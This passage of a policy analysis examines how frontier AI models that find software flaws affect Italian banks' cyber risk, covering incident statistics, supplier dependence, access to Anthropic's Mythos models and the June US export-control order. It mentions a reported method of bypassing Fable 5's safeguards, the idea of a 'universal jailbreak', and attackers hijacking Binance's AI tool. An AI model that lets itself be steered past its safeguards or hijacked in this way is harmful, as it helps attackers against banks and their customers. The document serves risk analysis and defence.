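Firefox is the best evidence for this. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox's maker, Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of searching with Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". The curl project has had a similar experience. But Pogorelec reports that Grinstead also said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. Fewer flaws may remain, but a better model still finds some that the last one could not, and attackers may get the better model too. Xiao and colleagues consider preventing flaws a more lasting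 solution, for example by rewriting important components in programming languages that rule out whole classes of memory error.

The argument that AI favours attackers is that finding flaws is faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. Attackers could also use each released patch to work out where the flaw was. After a successful search for flaws in widely used software, a bank that is slow to patch therefore has more patches to test and more published flaws that attackers could use against it, usually with the same staff.

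PwC told the Italian bankers that the advantage had shifted clearly to the attackers. Its slides contain no measurements to support this, and PwC advises banks on security programmes. One of its reasons was that models can combine minor flaws, each of which a bank might have tolerated, into a serious attack. According to Epoch AI, the technology companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos Preview do this.

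The lack of a catastrophe after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 is only weak evidence about what would follow the release of a stronger model without safeguards. Sceptics cite it because GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI responds that those comparisons used either the earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests that were too easy to separate the two models.

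Carlini and colleagues, in Anthropic's April assessment, expected attackers to benefit more during the transition and defenders in the long run. That seems right for the makers of browsers and operating systems, which can already search their own code and publish fixes within days. But a bank mostly uses software written by others. It benefits from a fix only after installing it, and until then the published fix helps attackers. For a bank, the transition will last until it patches faster than attackers can write exploits.

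### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). A theft on that scale from a financial firm, six months after the announcement of Mythos, looks like what supervisors had feared.

According to Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that hijacking the tool, which was Binance's own, was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI.

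If Segal is right, faster patching would have done little to protect Binance. The thieves deceived people and then misused a tool that the company trusted. AI mattered because the victim had given it access to something valuable. A bank that follows Panetta's advice to adopt AI quickly takes on the same kind of risk and has to decide what each tool may do and who can give it instructions.

One theft is not enough to show how much AI helps attackers. Binance's account comes from the victim, and the thieves may have used AI in ways that left no trace, such as preparing for the interviews. An exchange also differs from a bank in that nobody can reverse a completed cryptocurrency transfer. But the case is a reason to doubt that the largest losses will come from the kind of attack the benchmarks measure.

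### The December statement on cryptography

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, reports a different kind of flaw: while testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public.

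Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The findings do not break RSA-2048, a common standard in online finance, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

To fix a weak algorithm, a bank has to replace it everywhere it is used, rather than correct a line of code. The suppliers, payment systems and other banks it connects to also have to be able to use the new algorithm. Replacements exist in the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and are not affected by these weaknesses. Both companies now plan to complete their own switch in the first half of 2027.

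Some of the harm may already be under way. At ABI's conference in June, PwC warned about criminals who steal encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. PwC was talking about quantum computers, but a mathematical weakness in the encryption could also let criminals read the data, and changing the algorithm afterwards would not protect copies already stolen.

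## How exposed Italian banks and their IT suppliers were

Panetta said in the Concluding Remarks that there were 80 per cent more IT incidents involving Italian banks in 2023-25 than in the previous three years. Cyber incidents, a smaller group made up almost entirely of attacks, had doubled. He did not give the number of incidents, but said they had not caused significant losses. According to an endnote in Banca d'Italia's English text, the data cover payment and electronic-money institutions as well as banks.

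### The counts behind the percentages

Banks have had to report major incidents to the Bank of Italy since 2015, and payment and electronic-money institutions since 2017, according to an October analysis by Banca d'Italia (2024). *Framework segnaletico di Vigilanza degli incidenti operativi o di sicurezza*, by four of the bank's staff (Cusmano, Cappa and colleagues, 2025), gives yearly incident counts up to 2024, and Banca d'Italia's *Relazione sulla gestione e sulla sostenibilità* (2026) gives the figure for 2025.

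| Period | All major incidents | Cyber | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 82 | 26 | 56 |
| 2021 | 96 | 20 | 76 |
| 2022 | 99 | 15 | 84 |
| 2023 | 130 | 37 | 93 |
| 2024 | 188 | 40 | 148 |
| 2025 | 137 | 31 | 106 |
| 2020-22 | 277 | 61 | 216 |
| 2023-25 | 455 | 108 | 347 |
| Increase | 64% | 77% | 61% |

These increases are smaller than Panetta's. Matching his figures would require about 181 incidents in 2025, 45 of them cyber. The most likely explanation is that the bank counted 2025 incidents "on a consolidated basis", which probably means it counted several reports from one banking group as one. The earlier figures count every report separately. Using that method for 2025 would give a higher total, perhaps high enough to match Panetta's figures.

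Non-cyber incidents accounted for most of the rise, even though cyber incidents grew faster than the total. Of the 178 extra incidents in the table, 47 were cyber and 131 were not. Panetta's percentages give a similar split. For every 100 incidents in the first period, 22 were cyber, so doubling them adds 22. The total rose by 80, so the other 58 must have been breakdowns, mistakes and the like.

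Sources disagree on how fast attacks grew. In a Bank of Italy speech, Angelini (2024) cited 13 reports of attacks in 2022 and 30 in 2023, while Cusmano and colleagues count 15 and 37. Conference slides by Impenna give the same figures as Angelini, plus 12 for 2021, all from the bank's Financial Stability Report. The IMF reports 10 for 2020 and 35 for 2024. If these figures all belong to one narrower series, attacks more than tripled between 2020 and 2024, whereas in the table they rose by about half. The two series differ most in 2020, when foreign subsidiaries of Italian groups accounted for 32 of the 82 incidents. The narrower series may leave them out.

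Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, which collects reports from every sector, recorded 81 incidents in finance in 2023 and 178 in 2024, according to the IMF. The Bank of Italy's count of cyber incidents rose by three over the same period. Panetta's "doubled" is a reasonable summary of these figures, but it is too rough to show how much more often criminals now attack Italian banks.

### Whether the new reporting rules inflated the figures

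DORA replaced the national reporting scheme on 17 January 2025 and extended the duty to report to many more kinds of firm, which alone would raise the number of reports. According to the IMF, the Bank of Italy received 27 reports of cyberattacks in the first six months, nine of them from firms that had not had to report before, including eight asset managers.

Those nine do not explain Panetta's figures, because his endnote limits the data to the kinds of firm that were already reporting. Most of the rise also came before DORA applied. Firms reported an average of 92 incidents a year in 2020-22 and 159 a year in 2023 and 2024, an increase of 72 per cent. The increase for cyber incidents was 89 per cent. In 2025, DORA's first year, the published counts of total incidents and cyber incidents both fell.

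That fall is weak evidence of improvement, because DORA has its own thresholds for what makes an incident "major" and the change to consolidated counting may account for much of the drop. The cyber figures for 2025 are also hard to reconcile, with 27 reports in the first six months and 31 incidents in the whole year. Either the second half had very few incidents or the two figures count different things.

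A change in firms' reporting habits is harder to rule out than an effect of DORA. The share of firms covered by the old scheme that reported an incident rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 47 per cent in 2024. Some firms that reported nothing in 2020 may have had incidents they did not recognise as reportable. If so, incidents have risen by less than reports.

### What went wrong, and what it cost

Most of the non-cyber incidents in 2024 were malfunctions, mainly of software. About 30 per cent of them followed a change the firm or its supplier had made to an IT system. That is around 44 incidents, slightly more than the 40 that firms classed as cyber.

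Since a patch is a change to an IT system, the figure gives some support to banks that test patches before installing them. But "changes" also include new versions of programs and moves from one system to another, so patches probably caused only some of the 44.

The types of attack changed between 2023 and 2024, although the total number hardly did. Angelini said that the most common reports in 2023 were of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic so that customers can't reach it, and that some of the attackers appeared to have links to governments outside Europe. These attacks fell from 16 in 2023 to 4 in 2024. Of the 2024 reports, 20 involved malicious software, 18 involved unauthorised access, which can allow intruders to steal data or money, and 9 involved the deception of staff or executives. Some reports fell into more than one category.

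Malicious software and unauthorised access are also where a model like Mythos could help an attacker most. The published categories do not separate intruders who exploited an unpatched vulnerability from those who used a stolen password, so it is impossible to tell from these statistics how many of the attacks faster patching would have stopped.

Panetta's statement about losses holds for the financial system as a whole, but individual firms lost money. In 2024, firms put the cost above €2 million in seven of the 188 reports. The causes included malware, scams targeting firms' most senior people and faulty IT changes. The IMF attributes three such losses to cyberattacks. All these figures are firms' own estimates, and Cusmano and colleagues warn that the true cost may not emerge until long after an incident is closed, if at all.

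Customers mostly experienced the incidents as interruptions, which may not show up in banks' recorded losses. About 70 per cent of the 2024 incidents stopped a service, for an average of 21 hours, up from 9 hours the year before. Urgent services with potentially more than 100,000 users, such as online banking and cash machines, came back sooner, but their average outage still rose from about 5 hours to 13.

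Payment fraud, which the authorities count separately, cost far more. The IMF put losses at €246 million in 2024, or about 0.003 per cent of the value of payments, close to the EU average. Losses on fraudulent bank transfers doubled in a year. CERTFin, the financial sector's shared cyber emergency team, observed that in more than 90 per cent of fraud cases the customer had personally completed the payment, with full security checks. Patching a bank's software does not prevent fraud in which the customer is persuaded to send the money.

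Attacks made up 23 per cent of the incidents Italy reported in 2025, compared with 10 per cent across the EU. The EU figure comes from Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*, which summarises the European supervisors' first annual report on incidents under DORA. Italian firms may suffer relatively more attacks, be better at recognising them, or have fewer breakdowns worth reporting. With only 31 Italian cases, the comparison is not very reliable.

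### Dependence on suppliers

The number of reports rose by 45 per cent in 2024, although the number of separate events behind them fell from 113 to 103. Each event affected more firms on average, producing 1.83 reports compared with 1.15 in 2023.

Suppliers are the main reason. They were involved in about 45 per cent of the incidents reported in 2023, 65 per cent in 2024 and a little over half in 2025. The European report attributes nearly a third of incidents across the EU to the failure of an outside party, which is a stricter test than involvement.

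Small Italian banks and many other financial firms rely heavily on outside companies for their IT, according to the IMF. Under DORA, each firm now keeps a register of its IT contracts and reports it to its supervisor. The Bank of Italy first attempted such a census in 2020, when it asked smaller banks and non-bank firms about outsourcing of every kind. They listed more than 10,500 contracts with 2,500 direct suppliers, which used over 1,000 subcontractors.

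Cost is a poor guide to how much damage a supplier could do. A cheap program that every bank has installed can stop more payments than an expensive one used by a single bank. The five companies that share 40 per cent could therefore pose a greater risk than their average of 8 per cent each suggests, even though that share would not look alarming in most markets. The 40 per cent figure also averages over banks with very different needs. A large group can run many of its own systems, while small banks tend to buy the whole package. The IMF refers to two major IT suppliers to the less significant institutions whose cyber risks the Bank of Italy regularly inspects. The other suppliers in the market give little protection to a small bank that uses one of these two.

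The IMF counts 250 small banks and non-bank firms, 64 per cent of the total, that use cloud services, mainly to rent finished software. Suppliers may run some of this software on another company's machines, so two banks with different suppliers can still depend on the same data centre without knowing it. The DORA registers also cover subcontractors, which should help supervisors spot such cases.

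### How one supplier's failure spreads

Suppose a supplier runs the account systems of thirty small banks and installs a faulty update overnight. In the morning, the banks can't look up balances or release payments. Their apps stop working, and customers can't withdraw money from their cash machines. The mistake leads to thirty incident reports, and none of the banks can repair the fault itself. They also can't move their accounts to another supplier that day, because that takes months of preparation.

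By the afternoon, the outage is affecting firms that never used the supplier. A company whose customers bank with the thirty affected banks has not received the money it needed for wages. Other banks have not received payments they were expecting and have to find cash elsewhere. If the outage lasts, people who read about it may start to withdraw money from other small banks, including those whose systems are working.

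The Bank of Italy is building a model of these effects, which the IMF calls operational, financial and confidence contagion. When the IMF reviewed its work, the Bank had not fully mapped how they would spread. The IMF recommended using the registers to chart who depends on whom, and simulating the failure of a critical supplier shared by several banks to see who would run short of cash and which payments would fail to settle. Until someone does this, nobody can estimate how far the effects in the example above would spread. In 2025, 1,056 of the major incidents in the EU crossed borders, according to nocash.ro's *ESAs publish first Report on major ICT incidents under DORA* (2026).

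An attacker could replace the faulty update in the example with a malicious one, or use the supplier's connection to enter each bank. Ten of the 27 cyberattacks reported in the first half of 2025 came through the supply chain. Small banks' suppliers, however, have so far been much more likely to have operational failures than to let attackers in. In 2024, they were the source of 92 per cent of these banks' operational incidents and 37 per cent of their cyber incidents.

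Better tools for finding flaws could make obscure software, the kind that a few dozen small Italian banks use, a more attractive target. A criminal may not bother with it if an exploit takes weeks of expert work, but would have more reason to if it takes a few hours of computer time, because one exploit would give access to all of those banks. The Comitato per le politiche macroprudenziali (2026), the committee of Italian financial authorities that Panetta chairs, agreed in June that frontier AI could soon make attacks more likely, with potentially serious effects on individual firms and on financial stability.

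### Large banks and small banks

Large banks report most attacks. In 2024, cyber incidents made up 38 per cent of the reports from significant and foreign banks, 11 per cent of those from less significant banks and 3 per cent of those from payment and electronic-money institutions. In the first half of 2025, significant banks sent ten reports of attacks and less significant banks sent five, although there are about ten times as many less significant banks.

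The low incident count for small banks is weak evidence of how well they would withstand a determined attacker. Large banks are probably more tempting targets, and they have more people watching for intruders, so they may notice attacks that a small bank would miss. Whether an incident counts as major also depends partly on how many customers and transactions it affects, so an attack that paralyses a small bank might not meet that criterion.

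Outside testing concentrates on the large banks too. All the significant Italian banks took part in the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test, which examined how 109 European banks would recover from a severe attack. They had plans, but these could be improved. When the IMF visited, the authorities were still discussing whether to extend such tests to smaller banks. Since 2022 Italian firms have also volunteered for eleven exercises in which hired experts attack live systems as real attackers would. Five of the firms were banks and only one was an IT supplier.

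In the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey on financial technology, banks and other firms reported investing about €1 billion in innovative technology, most of it by a small number of firms. Non-bank lenders often included digital technology in their strategy, but the Bank of Italy judged that they made limited use of it. The OECD's *L'intelligenza artificiale nei mercati finanziari italiani* (2026), a joint project with the Bank of Italy based partly on its own survey, proposes measures to encourage wider experimentation with AI while managing the risks. Small firms will probably get much of their AI from the suppliers that already run their other systems, which would make them more dependent on those suppliers.

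That dependence also helps small banks, because a specialist supplier can afford security staff that a bank with a dozen branches cannot, and it can install one patch for all its clients at once. Small banks' exposure to AI-assisted attacks therefore depends largely on how well a few suppliers find and fix flaws in their own systems.

### What supervisors found

Panetta said that supervisors had found shortcomings but did not specify them. The Bank of Italy had already drawn attention to its findings on IT security among the firms it supervises directly in December 2024, weeks before DORA applied (Banca d'Italia, 2024). It then asked those firms to assess themselves against the regulation. Their answers showed uneven compliance, and the main concerns were how they managed IT risk and suppliers. Firms have some reason to rate themselves generously, so the actual gaps are probably at least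 as large as those they reported.

The Bank of Italy reached a similar view in its annual review of the firms it supervises. It found no significant change in their overall riskiness in 2025, but scored operational risk cautiously and concluded that firms still had to manage IT and cyber risk better, including when suppliers run their systems.

Between 2022 and mid-2025, inspectors carried out 196 inspections that covered cyber security as part of operational risk. They found material deficiencies in some, but the IMF does not say how many. They also inspected four IT suppliers in full and had started on a fifth. Inspectors gave the suppliers no overall score because the Bank of Italy does not supervise them directly.

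IT risk received the worst average score in the ECB's annual review of large banks, according to the PwC slides from ABI's June conference. Besides the weaknesses in outsourcing and vulnerability testing, the slides list weaknesses in controlling who can access which systems, removing unneeded features that an intruder could use, and dividing networks into separate compartments. These defences matter once an exploit has worked. Without a well-divided network, for example, a bank may lose everything connected to a machine with an unpatched flaw, rather than that machine alone. The findings cover the whole euro area, so they do not show whether Italian banks do better or worse than others.

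### The IMF's 2026 assessment

The IMF's latest assessment of Italy's financial system, published in 2026, judges the stability of the system as a whole, not the security of its banks. The IMF says such assessments leave out operational risk at individual firms. A separate technical note covers only cyber risk, but it reviews how well the authorities supervise that risk and expressly excludes the resilience of the firms themselves.

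The note is fairly complimentary about the authorities. It credits them with strong leadership and says that Italy had begun incident reporting and advanced testing before DORA required them. Its twelve recommendations mostly extend existing work, with more attention to cyber risk during inspections, more independent audits of small banks and further stress tests, including tests of how a firm would leave its supplier.

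In the three years before the review, the authorities had imposed no sanctions specifically for breaches of cyber rules, because they treated poor cyber security as a form of poor organisation and controls. They did penalise serious organisational failings, and the Italian law that implements DORA has since allowed separate penalties for cyber breaches. The IMF urged them to use these powers where necessary. It also recommended more staff training and shifting resources towards on-site inspection of cyber risk. The Bank of Italy had 40 specialists in IT and cyber risk in banking and financial supervision, and the authorities had been adding such staff, according to the note.

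The IMF team visited in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The final text, completed in July 2026, adds that advanced AI models are "dramatically lowering the barriers" to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but the evidence and most of the reasoning predate that announcement. This matters most for the pace of repairs. According to the note, payment systems and market infrastructures can take several years to fix weaknesses that overseers have identified.

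## What contact with AI developers could and could not secure

Contact with a developer can range from an occasional phone call to running an unreleased model on a payment system's code. Panetta did not say where the Bank of Italy's contacts fell in that range, and their value to Italian banks depends on it.

### What a central bank could ask for

A central bank might ask a developer to warn it before releasing a model, to tell it about flaws the model has already found, to let it use the model on its own systems, or to give access to the banks it supervises.

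| Request | What it would allow | Whether Panetta's words cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a release | Having staff, contracts and emergency plans ready on the day | Implied by "to prepare" in the Italian text |
| Flaws already found | Disconnecting or watching affected machines before a patch exists | No |
| Use on its own systems | Finding flaws in software that nobody else will check | Yes, but only once a model is public |
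| Access for supervised banks | Letting banks and their suppliers check their own software | Partly: he wanted to protect their systems but did not say who would run the model |

A developer can easily give notice of a release, but a bank learns from it only when trouble may start, not where. The notice can also be very short. Anthropic said on 2 June that models of the Mythos class would reach all customers within weeks, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026). Its first public model of that class, Claude Fable 5, was already out by 12 June, so a bank that relied on the announcement had ten days at most. Regular contact could have given the Bank of Italy more time, if Anthropic was willing to share its plans with a foreign authority.

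A central bank that learns of a flaw in Windows or Firefox can do little except protect the affected machines, because only the maintainers can patch it. Each additional person who knows about an unpatched flaw might also leak it. General lessons are safer to pass on than details of specific flaws, and Payment Expert (2026) expected the early testers' findings to reach the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies.

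Access to Mythos would let the Bank of Italy search its own systems for weaknesses that vendors' patches don't cover. The bank receives Windows fixes whether or not it has contact with Anthropic, but outsiders are unlikely to search the programs that central banks wrote for their own payment systems. In May, large American banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2026).

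The supervised banks would benefit in the same way, but many small ones do not have the code for the systems they use; their IT suppliers do. A scheme that admitted banks but not those suppliers would miss much of the software that matters most to small Italian banks.

### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic decided who could join Project Glasswing. Besides JPMorganChase, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. According to Anthropic, members could use Mythos Preview only for defensive work, such as searching their own code, examining compiled programs and simulating attacks on their own systems. Members were to share what they learned with one another where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

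Cost was a minor obstacle. Anthropic's $100 million in credits covered most early use. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The price has since fallen by about two thirds, to $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Access was harder to get, and Anthropic required each of the roughly 150 organisations it added on 2 June to meet its security standards first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the new members are in more than 15 countries but does not name the countries or the members. Many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on, and the expansion also added the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

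Few Italian institutions would look important by that measure, because Italy has about 59 million inhabitants and even an attack that reached all of them would fall well short of it. A supplier to thirty small banks would have had a weak case for inclusion, however much those banks depended on it. The Bank of Italy had a stronger case because the payment systems it helps to run serve the whole euro area.

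In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with a larger verification programme that has three levels of access. Security teams now apply for the level that suits their work, and existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access level. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, but a bank no longer has to wait for the company to identify it as critical.

### Who had access in Europe and Italy

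No Italian bank or authority is known to have had access to Mythos when Panetta spoke on 29 May. On 19 May, Payment Expert reported that it understood no European-based institution was among the early users. The British AI Security Institute, whose tests of the model appeared in April, was an exception. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* lists it separately from the mainly American partners.

Europeans had heard for weeks that access to Anthropic's Mythos model was close. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said on 16 April that British financial institutions would get the model within a week. Ten days later, Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) carried a Reuters story in which unnamed sources said European banks would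 get access within days or weeks, subject to security checks.

It did not happen. Payment Expert says the US government stepped in because it feared that such capabilities could fall into the wrong hands or spread too widely abroad. Its account confuses the order of events, placing the choice of partners after the intervention, although Anthropic had named them on 7 April. But Reuters also described strict American restrictions in a July report on British banks. Only a few banks in Britain had access by then, mainly the local operations of US lenders, and the head of one of the largest British banks said that big lenders still had no timeline for getting it.

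Anthropic made its first offer to an EU body the weekend after Panetta's speech, when it told the European Commission that it would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA did not yet have access. Commission officials had flown to San Francisco to press their case, and an ENISA spokesperson told reporters that the conditions were "still being agreed", The Next Web reported. One issue was how much Anthropic would be able to see of EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to Heise. A source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* also wanted a framework that guaranteed secure access.

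ENISA received Mythos 5 on or shortly before 10 September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). It was already testing a model from OpenAI. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which configuration of Mythos ENISA had. A version with stronger safeguards could give quite different results.

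ENISA's access helps Italian banks only indirectly. The agency can judge how dangerous the model is and warn others, but its access does not let banks use the model on their own software. The growing use of Anthropic's ordinary products in Italy does not let them do so either. In September, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Anthropic* reported that the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, the insurers Generali and Unipol and the postal group Poste Italiane were extending Claude Code, a programming tool, to more of their developers. Anthropic had announced in May that it would open an office in Milan. These commercial ties involve a product that anyone can buy, though they do give large Italian firms contacts at the company.

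### Whether a bank can wait for the public version

Criminals could get a public model on the same day as the Bank of Italy, so contact with the model's developer helps only by shortening the work left after its release.

Take a bank that needs 60 days to approve a new model, sign the contract and train its staff. It then needs 10 days to search its software and 30 days to repair what it finds. Criminals with the same model find one of the flaws 10 days after the release. (The numbers are invented.)

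| When the bank gets ready | When it repairs the flaw | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| It starts preparing on release day | Day 100 | 90 |
| It has finished preparing by release day | Day 40 | 30 |
| It has prepared and gets the model 30 days early | Day 10 | 0 |

Good preparation removes two thirds of this bank's exposure, which is probably the best case for what Panetta described. But it does not speed up repairs. If repairs took 120 days instead of 30, the same preparation would still save 60 days and leave the bank exposed for 120. A month of early access would reduce that only to 90. A bank that is slow to make repairs therefore has more to gain from speeding them up than from contact with an AI developer.

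In the example, the bank and the criminals are equally well placed, which is too pessimistic for software the bank wrote itself. The bank can give the model its source code and internal documents, while outsiders have to probe the running system. For software bought from a supplier, the bank may not have the source code either.

Public models also have safeguards. Anthropic said its staff and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its release. It said none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of the model's cyber abilities at once. Testers at the US Commerce Department later called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's account in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5*. If the safeguards hold, criminals do not get the model's full abilities on release day,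 and the bank has more time than in the example.

Anthropic does not expect its safeguards to hold perfectly. It says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and that it aims to make one expensive to produce and quick to detect. The safeguards also apply only to Anthropic's customers. On 2 June the company warned that other companies might release models of this class without such protection.

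Safeguards also complicate Panetta's plan. They cannot easily distinguish a bank testing its own defences from a thief probing them, and Anthropic admitted that many users found those on Fable 5 too broad. When they block a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A central bank that waited for the public version would get one with restricted cyber abilities. To use the full model on its own systems, it would have to apply to be a trusted user, the kind of special access that Panetta did not ask for.

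The other reply is that restricted release gives software makers time to patch. Every patch that came from Glasswing's searches protects users who never had access to the model. Mythos Preview also helped many members write patches and check new code before releasing it. But Fable 5 came out only about two months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and patching was still the bottleneck. The head start also did little for software that no member maintained, such as a small Italian supplier's account system.

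Before the June expansion, Anthropic had released Claude Security, a product that uses the company's public models to search code for flaws and suggest patches. Those models were closer to Mythos at finding flaws than at exploiting them, so a bank could have started using them in May and learned how long its own repairs took before a stronger model arrived.

### The June export-control order

On 12 June, two weeks after the speech, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company received the order at 5.21 pm Eastern time, which was 11.21 on Friday night in Rome. To be sure of complying, it switched both models off for everybody.

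The government gave no details of its national security concern in the order. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said a demonstration of the method had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Cybersecurity News (2026) traces the concern to executives at Amazon and reviewers at the National Security Agency. More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hindering legitimate defence.

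Punto Informatico's *Accesso a Claude Mythos consentito a tutti, ma non all'UE* reported on 19 June that more than 200 organisations kept access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing despite the order, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter named only the two newer models. ENISA was not among them, though it had been due to settle the last details of its access at a meeting on 18 June.

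Access came back in stages that favoured Americans:

- 26 June: the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100.
- 30 June: the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved US organisations.

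Fable 5 had been unavailable for 19 days. This would have inconvenienced a bank that used it to look for flaws, but the bank could have switched to a weaker Anthropic model, since the company's other models kept working. A bank that had built Fable 5 into a service for customers, or into its overnight intrusion detection system, would have had a more serious problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* that such controls can affect any internal tool or automated agent that sends requests to a restricted model.

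Spreading the risk across American developers would not have removed it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In return for the end of the controls, Anthropic promised to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases models. Even notice of a release, the least a central bank might want, now depends partly on the US government, which is not among the Bank of Italy's contacts as Panetta described them.

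### What the ECB and other authorities did

The ECB concentrated on what it could demand of banks without a developer's consent. In mid-April its supervisors were gathering information and planned to raise the risk in their regular dialogue with banks, but no special meeting of top managers had yet been arranged, according to Reuters' *ECB to warn banks about risks from Anthropic AI's new model* (2026). Its tone had changed by 13 May, when the ECB published an interview, *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), in which Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of its supervisory board, told euro-area banks to prepare quickly. Insurance Journal quotes him as saying that lack of access to Mythos "is not an excuse for inaction" and made it even more critical for banks to act.

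According to a timeline in the PwC slides from ABI's June conference, supervisors spoke individually with significant banks on 22 May about how they would handle urgent updates, and the ECB met with all of them on 26 May. Some of the large Italian banks also discussed Mythos with the Bank of Italy that month, so domestic contacts had begun before Panetta mentioned them. IVASS held a meeting for insurers on 28 May.

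Elderson wanted American institutions to use the 26 May meeting to tell their European counterparts what their testing had shown, according to Yellow's *ECB Summons 111 Eurozone Banks Over Claude Mythos Cyber Risks*. This was a sensible way round the lack of access, because the ECB supervises the European units of several US banks, including JPMorganChase. It therefore had some of the early users' subsidiaries in the room and did not have to ask Anthropic for anything. Elderson also warned that attackers could now work back from a patch to the flaw in 30 minutes. His figure is close to what Anthropic's researchers later found in their Firefox test, though it covers finding the flaw, not building a full exploit.

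In July, the ECB acted on the warning by giving banks until 31 October to draw up a plan with concrete measures, the money and people to carry them out, and a date for each, Punto Informatico reported. The requirement also applied to the European units of Goldman Sachs, Citi, Morgan Stanley and JPMorganChase (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). According to PwC's preview of the letter, which it marked as still to be confirmed, banks could ask to postpone work on unrelated IT weaknesses and would have until February 2027 to complete the annual IT risk questionnaire. If the final letter kept those concessions, the ECB had accepted that the same few specialists could not do all this work at once.

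The ECB could demand repairs and simulated attacks, but it could not provide the model that would make the attacks more realistic. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* objected on these grounds that the ECB "holds a framework, not a tool". For most banks, though, lacking the model mattered less than their failure to install patches they already had and fix weaknesses that inspectors had pointed out, and the ECB could insist that they do both. The largest American banks did have the model, but their supervisors had set no formal expectations by 29 May, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026).

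Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, openly asked for access. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported that its president, Joachim Nagel, told a conference in Rome on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have such technology, to avoid distorting competition. According to it-daily's *Banks worried*, his colleague Theurer wanted the Commission and European governments to make an official request to the company, "or rather the United States". Events in June showed that he was right to name the United States. By late April, supervisors in Britain, Japan and India were also examining the risks.

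The Commission sought access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic. Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow* reports that Economic Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said the company had briefed officials on the model's technical details, and that Brussels was looking for a way to let European banks and companies test their defences with it. Panetta's aim of being ready for public models was modest compared with these requests.

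### How much leverage the authorities had

The European authorities had little power to make Anthropic hurry. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May calling for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU's AI Act would give the Commission enforcement powers over the most capable models from 2 August, and that it would then ensure access if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

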